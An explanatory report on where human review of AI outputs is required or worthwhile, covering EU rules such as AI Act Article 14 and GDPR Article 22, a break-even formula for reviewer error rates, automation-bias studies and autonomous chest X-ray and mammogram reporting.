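# Where human sign-off is still required in deployed AI: law, medicine and software, task by task

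## What is a required human check, and what can justify one?

A required human check is a rule that a person must review what an AI system produces. These rules now vary widely by task. A mammography system from the German company Vara may report a scan as normal without a radiologist looking at it. In several American states, an insurer's software may approve a treatment, but only a doctor or other qualified clinician may deny one. At many software companies, no code change, whether written by a person or an AI, can go live until a second person approves it.

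These rules apply to tasks, not to whole professions. Radiologists who work alongside Vara's system still read the scans it does not clear. Legislators have treated an insurer's approval of a knee operation differently from its refusal, although the insurer works from the same file in both cases. A wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal leaves a patient in pain. Whether AI can replace doctors or lawyers therefore depends, for each kind of output, on what can go wrong, whom the error would hurt, and whether a person looking at the output would notice it.

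### Forms of check, and who imposes them

Four forms of check recur across law, medicine and software.

- Prior approval: a person reviews every output before it takes effect.
- Retrospective review: a person reviews every output after it has taken effect.
- Sampled audit: a person reviews a random share of outputs, in order to estimate the error rate.
- Referral: the system decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person.

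Human sign-off is a named person's approval, without which an AI output may not take effect. Only prior approval guarantees it in every case. Under referral, only the cases sent to a person get sign-off. The safety of referral depends on how well the system's confidence tracks its accuracy, because errors made with high confidence never reach the reviewer. Retrospective review cannot prevent an error but can cut it short, which helps a lot with a monthly benefit payment and very little with a drug already injected.

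A sampled audit protects almost no individual from an error, but it estimates how often errors occur. If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen outputs and finds no errors, the true error rate is unlikely to be 1 per cent or more, because at 1 per cent a sample of that size would be error-free only about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An organisation can use this figure to decide whether it still needs a heavier form of check.

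The obligation may come from a statute, a court rule, a professional duty, an industry standard, a contract or a company's own policy. The source determines who can remove the check and what happens to someone who skips it. A legislature has to vote to repeal a statute, while a manager can quickly rewrite company policy. A lawyer or doctor who neglects a professional duty risks their licence, and a firm that ignores an industry standard may lose a certificate that its customers require. A breach of contract matters only if the other side chooses to enforce it. Several of these obligations can apply to the same task, so a check may remain after the statute is repealed because an insurance contract still requires it.

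Law can also encourage a human check without requiring one. *Humans in the Loop*, by the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), sorts existing rules into those that require, encourage, discourage or prohibit a human in an algorithmic decision. It cites a survey that found more than forty government policies requiring one. Liability rules can encourage a check indirectly. For example, a hospital may keep a doctor's signature on a report because its lawyers prefer it, even though no statute requires it.

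### Three grounds and their tests

A rule that makes someone spend time on every output needs a reason. There are three main reasons, and better systems directly weaken only one of them, leaving the other two largely unchanged.

The capability ground for a required check is that the system makes errors a reviewer would correct. A check rests on this ground if it would be dropped once the system was measured to be more accurate than the reviewer. A vendor's assurance doesn't count as a measurement. The comparison that matters is between the system alone and the system with that reviewer, because a reviewer who is less accurate overall may still catch a few of the system's mistakes, and a more accurate one may change some of its correct answers to wrong ones.

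The liability ground is that someone identifiable must answer for harm and pay for it. The test is whether the check would lapse if another party answered for the harm and could pay. That party must meet both conditions. A start-up that accepts all responsibility in its terms of service but has no insurance has answered for the harm without being able to pay for it. An anonymous compensation fund can pay, but leaves no one identifiable to answer for the harm.

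If a check survives both tests, it rests on the legitimacy ground, which is that the person affected has a claim to a human decision, however accurate the machine is. This is the hardest of the three grounds to verify because it is identified by elimination, and a check can also survive both tests out of habit or because somebody earns a living from it. The remaining reason counts as legitimacy only if the affected person could offer it on their own behalf.

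An invented case shows how the tests work. A city uses software to decide applications for a winter heating grant from income records and meter readings, and an officer must approve each decision before the letter goes out. If an audit finds the software wrong in 2 cases out of 100 and officers working alone wrong in 5, and if officers reviewing the software's decisions introduce as many errors as they correct, the capability ground for the check no longer holds. The city may still want the officer's name on the letter so that a household left without heating knows whom to hold responsible. But if the city accepts responsibility itself, budgets for compensation and doesn't require the household to prove that an officer was at fault, the liability ground no longer holds either.

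The remaining ground for the check is the applicant's claim to be heard by a person with the power to change the result. An applicant whose boiler failed last week, after the meter reading, wants to tell somebody so, and she has this claim whatever the audit figures show. The claim covers only refusals, since nobody who receives the grant complains that a machine awarded it. The rule that "an officer approves every decision" had three grounds, and with two of them removed, only a rule about refusals is justified.

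The case also shows why every test must be applied. A check with two reasons behind it is still justified if one of them no longer holds. If the city had asked only whether a more accurate system would make the officer unnecessary, it would have answered no and might have wrongly concluded that accuracy was never a reason for the check.

### The roles a person may fill

Crootof, Kaminski and Price define a human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision. They complain that policymakers who require one rarely explain what the person is for. They list nine illustrative roles, which overlap in practice: corrective, resilience, justificatory, dignitary, accountability, stand-in, friction, "warm body" and interface.

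The corrective role matches the capability ground. A person may fix a plain factual error, counter a bias the system absorbed from its data, or adjust an output that is right in general but wrong in a particular case. For example, software may calculate the risk of an operation on the assumption that blood transfusions are available when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. In the closely related resilience role, a person takes over when the system fails, as a pilot does when the autopilot fails. This role can remain justified even when the system's average accuracy is high, because the system can still break down.

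The paper's cautionary example for the corrective role is MIDAS, software that Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse people of fraud and begin seizing their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93 per cent of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent in cases a person had reviewed. The two figures come from different sets of cases, so the gap between them does not measure what the reviewers contributed, and a 44 per cent error rate is weak support for human review. After a class action, the state nonetheless committed to involving a human in every fraud determination.

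Crootof, Kaminski and Price call the reasoning behind such promises the MABA-MABA trap, after the old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A policymaker notices a weakness in the algorithm and adds a human who has the matching strength, often wrongly assuming that the combination will have the strengths of both. The human's new job may be mostly watching for rare failures, and people are bad at staying vigilant for long.

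Legitimacy can justify a human check through two roles, the justificatory and the dignitary. In the justificatory role, a person gives reasons so that whoever loses can decide whether to accept or contest the result. The article cites a 2021 study in which the perceived legitimacy of a decision fell as AI involvement rose, although how the decision-maker had gathered the data mattered far more. Perceived legitimacy is a weak proxy for actual legitimacy, since an official who invents a plausible reason afterwards may make a decision seem more legitimate without making it so. On the strong version of the dignitary role, a machine's decision about a person treats that person as an object, whatever the procedure. On the weaker version, the human matters for what he or she does, such as listening or reconsidering. The weaker version is easier to defend, but progress in AI could undermine it, because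 a machine might one day perform those functions.

The article is most sceptical of the accountability role, which corresponds to the liability ground. A person can fairly answer for a decision if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make it. The researchers M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call someone who lacks these a "liability sponge", meaning a person who takes the blame for a result they could not have changed. When the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel in 2017, killing ten sailors, a confusing steering display played a large part. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide and later bought a modified version of the same system. The liability ground therefore justifies a check only if the person who signs could have refused to.

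The other roles don't fit any of the three grounds. A stand-in is there to show that somebody did something about automation. A "warm body" is there to keep a job, which may be a decent aim of labour policy but serves the worker rather than the patient or litigant. An interface role links the system to its human users. Friction comes closest to being a separate ground, because a person who must approve each trade slows high-frequency trading, which limits how far an error spreads before anyone notices. But a timer would do that just as well, unless the person uses the time to check the trade.

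### Two general European rules

Most rules in law, medicine and software apply to specific tasks. The European Union also has two general rules, with different justifications.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first is stand-alone systems for the uses listed in Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The second is AI that is a product covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, where the product needs third-party assessment. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the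 system's capacities and limits, spot anomalies and interpret the output correctly. They must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system.

Article 14 requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the risk, so a sampled audit with a working stop button might be enough for some systems. It requires prior sign-off in only one case. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

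The stated aim of Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which places it mainly on the capability ground. Yet it sets no minimum share of wrong outputs that an overseer must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the tests that regulators might adopt, from a checklist to an expensive empirical study of whether oversight works. An overseer who corrects nothing could pass the checklist. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also objects that the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a hospital can make a well-designed screen ineffective by giving its reviewer forty seconds a case.

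Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to cover Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope and left the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law. For medical devices and other products still covered, the Commission may limit Article 14 where product law already gives equal protection.

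The second general rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is already in force. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as contractual necessity or the person's explicit consent. A national or EU statute can also authorise such decisions if it provides safeguards. Where a company relies on contract or consent, the person may still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the result, so the human check happens after the decision and only on request. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself the automated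 decision if a lender draws strongly on it, so a company cannot avoid the rule by having a clerk pass on the score.

Article 22 has no exception for accuracy, so a lender whose model outperforms every loan officer in Europe is under the same ban as one whose model is mediocre. This is what one would expect of a rule based on legitimacy. The consent exception also fits such a rule, since people can waive what others owe them personally, while safety rules seldom allow waivers. If the city with the heating grant were in the EU, it would need a statute authorizing it to refuse anyone by software alone.

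That may change, because the Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that the proposal abandons the model of a ban with limited exceptions. Member states seemed to share the objection early in the year. A draft compromise in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council settled its position on the whole package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and will next negotiate with the European Parliament. Until the two agree on a text, the existing ban applies.

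## When does a human reviewer reduce errors?

A human check required on capability grounds, such as oversight under Article 14, has to improve decisions. But a reviewer can add errors as well as remove them, and three rates determine which effect is larger.

### The break-even error rate

Suppose every output of a system is either right or wrong, and a person reviews each one before it takes effect. The system's error rate, e, is the share of outputs that are wrong. The detection rate, d, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The false override rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes.

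After review, the errors that the reviewer missed make up e(1 − d) of all outputs. The errors that the reviewer introduced make up (1 − e)f. The error rate after review is therefore

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Review reduces errors when this sum is smaller than e, which happens when the reviewer removes more errors, ed, than he or she adds, (1 − e)f. Solving for e gives the condition

e > f / (d + f)

A reviewer who corrects 60 per cent of errors and wrongly changes 2 per cent of correct outputs (d = 0.6, f = 0.02) reduces errors only when the system's error rate is above the break-even point of 0.02/0.62, or about 3.2 per cent. If the system is wrong 10 per cent of the time, 1,000 outputs contain 100 errors. The reviewer corrects 60 of them and spoils 18 of the 900 correct outputs, which leaves 58 errors, or 5.8 per cent. If the system is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, 1,000 outputs contain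 10 errors. The same reviewer corrects 6 and spoils about 20 of the 990 correct outputs, so the error rate rises to about 2.4 per cent.

Review reduces errors when the system produces fewer than d/f correct outputs for each wrong one, whatever the reviewer's overall accuracy. In this example, d/f is 30. A reviewer who intervenes more often, correcting 90 per cent of errors but also changing 10 per cent of correct outputs, has a ratio of only 9 and increases errors if the system is wrong less than 10 per cent of the time.

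Errors seldom cost the same, though the calculations so far have counted them equally. In a hypothetical laboratory where software reads blood samples, an uncorrected error costs £1,000 in later treatment, and a false override costs £50 for a needless repeat test. The software misreads 10 of every 1,000 samples. The reviewer corrects six of these, preventing £6,000 of harm, but wrongly overrides about 20 correct readings, causing about £1,000. Errors rise from 10 to about 24, but review still saves about £5,000, or £5 a sample. It is worthwhile if the reviewer costs less than £5 a sample, which at £60 an hour allows up to five minutes for each.

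Review is worthwhile when edM − (1 − e)fV > c, where M is the harm from a missed error, V the harm from a false override and c the cost of reviewing one output. It can stop being worthwhile as the system's error rate falls. If the laboratory's software improves to one error in 1,000, the reviewer prevents £600 of harm but causes £1,000, so review does more harm than good even if it costs nothing.

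The work of reviewing AI outputs is easy to underestimate, because it includes repairing them as well as reading them. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary-care conversations. The AI's draft replies to patients often missed clinical context and in some cases could add to the doctor's editing work.

### Pairs compared with the machine alone

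Few studies report all three rates. More often, researchers measure how well a person, the AI and the two together perform the same task. If the pair does better than the person alone, that shows the AI is useful, but not that review reduces errors.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

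In more than 95 per cent of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which resembles human sign-off. But many participants were students or online workers, and the results varied widely.

In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, human involvement increased the AI's errors on one task and reduced them on another. People judged whether hotel reviews were fake and, in a separate task, classified pictures of birds. The AI alone was wrong 27 per cent of the time on both. On the hotel reviews, people were wrong 45 per cent of the time alone and 31 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, they were wrong 19 per cent of the time alone and 10 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it.

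Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) later repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, pooling 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results included the AI working alone, so most of this literature can't be used to tell whether adding a human reviewer improves on the AI's results. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

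The best-known trial in medicine, now mainly of historical interest, tested whether GPT-4 helped doctors diagnose written cases (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*). According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 doctors scored 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, while the model alone scored 16 points above the group without it. Later trials found that doctors do gain from AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2025 trial in which doctors with GPT-4 managed patients better but more slowly, and a 2026 trial in which AI improved diagnosis whether doctors consulted it before or after forming their own view. Neither trial showed that doctors with AI did better than the AI alone. This does not prove that the doctors made the AI's results worse, but it gives no support for relying on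 doctors to correct the AI.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, published enough detail to estimate all three rates. In their trial, eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases with and without an AI system, at least four weeks apart. Accuracy rose from 83.2 to 91.7 per cent with the AI, and all eight pathologists improved. But the AI's suggestion was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3 per cent. The pathologists reached the right diagnosis in 26 of those 120, so d was about 0.22. The published counts also imply that they reached a wrong diagnosis in about 7 per cent of the readings where the AI was right.

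At those rates, review would reduce errors only if the system were wrong more than about a quarter of the time. Accepting every suggestion would have produced an error rate of 2.3 per cent instead of more than 8. Guo and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and there are reasons for caution. With eight readers per case, the 120 wrong suggestions came from only about 15 different cases. The system also did much worse on another task, wrongly predicting spread to the lymph nodes in 95 of 300 patients whose cancer had not spread there.

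### Why reviewers miss errors

A reviewer's detection rate can vary, and the best-documented reason for a low one is automation bias. At the extreme, a reviewer who accepts everything has a d and an f of zero and leaves the error rate unchanged. A doctor who signs a batch of insurance denials unread, or a programmer who approves every request from a coding agent, only adds delay.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, singles out an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Experience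 helped, but the most experienced still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The researchers invented the suggestions, so the experiment measures how doctors respond to supposed AI advice, not how any real product performs.

Training doctors to evaluate AI output critically does not stop its errors from misleading them. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered critical evaluation of its output, diagnosed six written cases. Half of them received ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the first group's reasoning scores averaged 84.9 per cent and the second group's 73.3 per cent. The first group named the correct top diagnosis in 90.5 per cent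 of cases, and the second group did so in 76.1 per cent.

Doctors could choose whether to consult the AI, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, doctors offered a flawed recommendation still made the right diagnosis about 62 per cent of the time. That is close to the d of 0.6 in the worked example, although some of these doctors never looked at the flawed advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

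Reviewing a finished draft seems harder than making a diagnosis with advice to hand. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary-care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, four of which contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts on average, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Each flawed draft got past at least 13 of them, yet 90 per cent of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy. If d, the share of flawed drafts caught, is one-third, the earlier assumption of 2 per cent for f would put the break-even at 5.7 per cent. The doctors may have been less careful than usual because no real patients were at risk.

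There is less evidence from live practice, and some of it is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases before they saw a specialist, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and those of doctors who did not. The doctors were evidently not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but this result doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong one.

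People also make the opposite mistake and reject correct suggestions, which raises f. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* concerns Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16 per cent of cases, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis. They rejected a wrong suggestion and made the right diagnosis in only about 5 per cent, so they would have made fewer errors by always agreeing with the system. Better systems may not solve this problem. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people rely more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants.

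Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. In visual search experiments, where people look for a target among distractors, the share of targets missed can rise from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent just because targets become less common. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) add in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that earlier studies found similar patterns in novices, radiologists and airport security officers. Observers can still tell a target from a distractor about as well as before, but they demand more evidence before reporting a target.

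Adding reviewers does not always reduce errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses data from students who looked for cancerous blood cells in sets of images where only 10 per cent contained one. The students missed 51.1 per cent of the cancerous cells, and a majority vote of seven students did even worse. When each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority wrong more often.

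A person who reviews a good AI system is in a similar position, because the target, an AI error, is rare. But most of the evidence comes from studies of images, so it applies to reading a drafted letter only by analogy. Observers who demand more evidence miss more errors but also raise fewer false alarms, so d and f both fall and the total number of errors need not rise. In the laboratory example, halving both rates would leave the break-even point unchanged but halve the value of the review, from £5 to £2.50 a sample. The lower detection rate does the most damage where a missed error is far worse than a false override, which is where reviewing a reliable system was most worth paying for.

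In one experiment, time pressure made the errors that got through more serious. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimates. The rate at which wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgment was about 7 per cent. A time limit did not increase this rate, but hurried experts relied more on the AI, and their estimates in the overturned cases were further from the truth.

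The reviewer and the system may also get the same cases wrong. This matters because d in the formula refers to the errors that the system actually makes. The lung pathologists were right in 83 per cent of all cases without help, but in only 22 per cent of the readings where the AI was wrong. Automation bias explains little of that gap. Guo and colleagues found that the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong suggestion in 93 of 120 readings, but in 81 of those the same pathologist had already been wrong without the AI. Only in the other 12 did the pathologist abandon a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one. A reviewer's general skill, or success at finding planted errors, can therefore be a poor guide to d.

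Finally, d may decline over years of use. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* reports that the share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent to about 22 per cent. A comparison of two periods cannot rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients.

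Some evidence suggests that training with AI can improve doctors' skills rather than erode them. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better, although the study included only six. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a Danish trial of 795 patients in which the adenoma detection rate was 59.1 per cent with AI and 46.6 per cent without it. Any loss of skill would matter most when the AI fails or is switched off, or when a doctor has to notice something it did not highlight.

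### Where review works, and how to improve it

Review is most valuable when the system is often wrong and the reviewer knows the task well. In notes produced by speech recognition, for example, human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent, according to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare. Omissions are harder to find than mistakes because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

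Doctors can also improve on poor advice in difficult cases. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested 228 American critical-care doctors on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Five experts had rated every possible treatment in advance. Doctors who saw a single AI recommendation chose an optimal treatment in 56.3 per cent of decisions, compared with 31.8 per cent if they had always followed the recommendation. Many chose a treatment close to the recommended one, with a somewhat different amount of fluid or of drugs that raise blood pressure.

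In the formula, e was about 68 per cent, far above any plausible break-even. The doctors did better than colleagues without AI, who chose optimally 47.1 per cent of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant. The way the advice was presented also mattered. Doctors who saw only a list of treatments to avoid did significantly worse, at 42.9 per cent, although Sivaraman and colleagues had thought that less prescriptive advice might encourage independent thinking.

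One design that aims to raise d has the reviewer decide before seeing the AI's answer. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a paper on face-matching experiments, cites preliminary evidence that this reduces over-reliance. It takes more work, since the reviewer has to do the whole task. Another design shows the reviewer the AI's reasons, which takes less work but is less dependable. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, although the 2026 update links them to larger gains over people working alone. *AI Consilium* cites a study in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

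Employers could also plant known errors among AI outputs so that reviewers encounter errors more often. Airport scanners similarly insert fake images of weapons among the real bags, as *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes. However, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that many attempts to reduce the rare-error effect have had little success.

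Feedback is one promising way to reduce reviewers' errors. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images and receive feedback on some of them. Cancerous cells appeared in 20 per cent of the images to be labelled. Participants missed fewer of them when half of the feedback images, instead of 20 per cent, showed cancerous cells. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses.

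The rule for who may override an output can matter as much as the reviewer's vigilance. Suppose two reviewers with the original rates (d = 0.6, f = 0.02) judge independently, and an output changes only if both would make the same change. Then d falls to 0.36 and f to 0.0004, which lowers the break-even from 3.2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. If either reviewer may change the output alone, d rises to 0.84 and f to almost 0.04, which raises the break-even to 4.5 per cent. Real reviewers are not fully independent, so the effects would be smaller in practice.

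Dividing the work between people and AI may help more than any of these changes. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although they warn that this association does not establish a cause. Referral is one way to divide the work.

Suppose a system makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, and 11 of them are among the 100 cases where its confidence is lowest. The original reviewer would raise the total to about 28 errors by checking all 1,000 cases, but would cut it to about 15 by checking only those 100. The reviewer would also see an error in about one case in nine instead of one in fifty, which should weaken the rare-error effect.

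## Which diagnoses and medical records can stand without a doctor's review?

For decades, since long before modern AI, hospital laboratories have used software to release routine blood results without human review and refer unusual ones to staff. The software compares each result with a set range and with the patient's previous result, and checks whether the analyser has reported a fault. A result that passes goes straight into the patient's record. If a potassium level has doubled since the day before, a member of staff looks at it first, because blood cells may have burst in the tube or the sample may belong to somebody else.

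The laboratory's director approves the rules and is responsible for them, so a person now signs off on each rule instead of each result. This works because staff can test the process directly by regularly running samples of known concentration through the analyser, and if a doctor disputes a result, they can look up the rule that released it. An AI model that reads images has no such list of rules for them to check.

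In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to give a diagnosis on its own. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage that can cause blindness. Primary-care clinics use it with no clinician interpreting the result, as The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* notes. The system either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

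In the trial behind the FDA's decision, which covered 900 patients at ten clinics, IDx-DR detected 87.4 per cent of cases of more than mild disease, missing about one in eight, and correctly cleared 89.5 per cent of the other patients. The missed cases are more tolerable because many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination, and the disease usually progresses slowly enough for the next test to catch them.

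### Chest X-rays

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports a chest X-ray only when it is highly confident that nothing is abnormal, and refers the rest to a radiologist. It was the first system to receive a CE mark for reporting normal chest X-rays without a clinician reading them. Medical devices need this mark to be sold in the EU.

AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a British evaluation based on 82,761 reports. Researchers used language software to sort the clinicians' reports into normal and abnormal, then compared them with ChestLink's results. ChestLink cleared 9,821 X-rays as normal, about 12 per cent of the total. Clinicians had reported an abnormality in 426 of these, or 4.3 per cent, but only 15, or 0.15 per cent of the cleared X-rays, were clinically significant.

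ChestLink missed one significant abnormality for about every 650 X-rays it cleared. Clinicians had called 37,048 of the X-rays normal. If the other 45,713 all contained some abnormality, ChestLink wrongly cleared just under 1 per cent of them. Both calculations treat the clinicians' reports as correct, although clinicians sometimes miss abnormalities or report ones that aren't there.

A radiologist would need roughly 500 to 650 hours to read the cleared X-rays at three to four minutes each, the usual pace at one Dutch hospital. This would uncover 15 significant abnormalities, each taking at least 33 hours to find. Radiologists could spend that time on other X-rays. The UK has about 30 per cent fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report, according to Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest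 X-rays by artificial intelligence*.

Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands uses ChestLink every day, but a doctor still validates each result before it goes out. Oxipit reports in a case study that, in tests on about 20,000 X-rays, the system could clear 15 to 20 per cent of them while correctly holding back 99.9 per cent of the abnormal ones, a measure known as sensitivity.

The case study attributes this check to Dutch medical law and the EU's AI Act. The AI Act is a weak reason, since its oversight duty does not yet apply to medical devices and would not require sign-off on every X-ray. The hospital is discussing shared responsibility with regulators, and early pilots are testing whether radiographers or physician assistants could validate the cleared X-rays instead.

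### Mammograms

Vara's certificate, issued in September 2026, covers a similar design for breast screening. The AI may report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them, and at least one radiologist reads each of the rest. The certificate applies only to organised screening programmes, so it does not cover a woman who sees a doctor because she has found a lump.

The system's operating point is the score below which a mammogram counts as normal. With a higher operating point, the system labels more mammograms normal but also misses more cancers. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe PRAIM, a large German study of Vara's software. The model gave each examination a score from 0 to 1, with 1 the most suspicious. The developers used past German screening data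 to choose a threshold that would label about 60 per cent of examinations normal.

In the certified version, a monitoring system called ATMON sets the operating point separately for each site, according to the company press release *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (VI Partners, 2026). The release does not give the target share of normal results or the number of missed cancers that Vara considers acceptable.

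ATMON also tracks changes in mammography equipment, the system's technical health and daily performance signals. It follows the cancer detection rate and the recall rate (the share of women called back for more tests). If these signals move outside set limits, Vara says, the site returns to full reading by radiologists. Sites need such monitoring. When researchers installed Google's mammography AI at 12 British sites, they had to recalibrate its threshold because the data there differed from earlier data, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

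The AI's most serious error, clearing a mammogram that shows a cancer, is also the hardest for ATMON to detect. No radiologist reads a cleared mammogram, so the cancer may go unnoticed until the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening about two years later. Nash and colleagues point out the same problem with chest X-rays and suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the cleared ones.

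For mammograms, this kind of sampled audit would have to be very large. In PRAIM, radiologists using the AI found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations that the AI had labelled normal, or about one in 7,700. At that rate, auditors would have to read about 23,000 cleared mammograms to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one cancer.

### What PRAIM and MASAI tested

In PRAIM, radiologists read every mammogram, so the study did not test reporting without a doctor's review. It covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023, and radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI. The software labelled clearly normal examinations and alerted radiologists who were about to pass a highly suspicious one as normal. With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women.

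These figures are statistically adjusted because some radiologists unexpectedly used the AI software for examinations labelled normal and switched to their usual software for the harder ones. Without the adjustment, the comparison would have been biased against the AI, because more of the cancers were in the examinations read without it.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations labelled normal. Detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than without AI, and recalls 15 per cent lower. When radiologists read everything, detection was 17.6 per cent higher than without AI.

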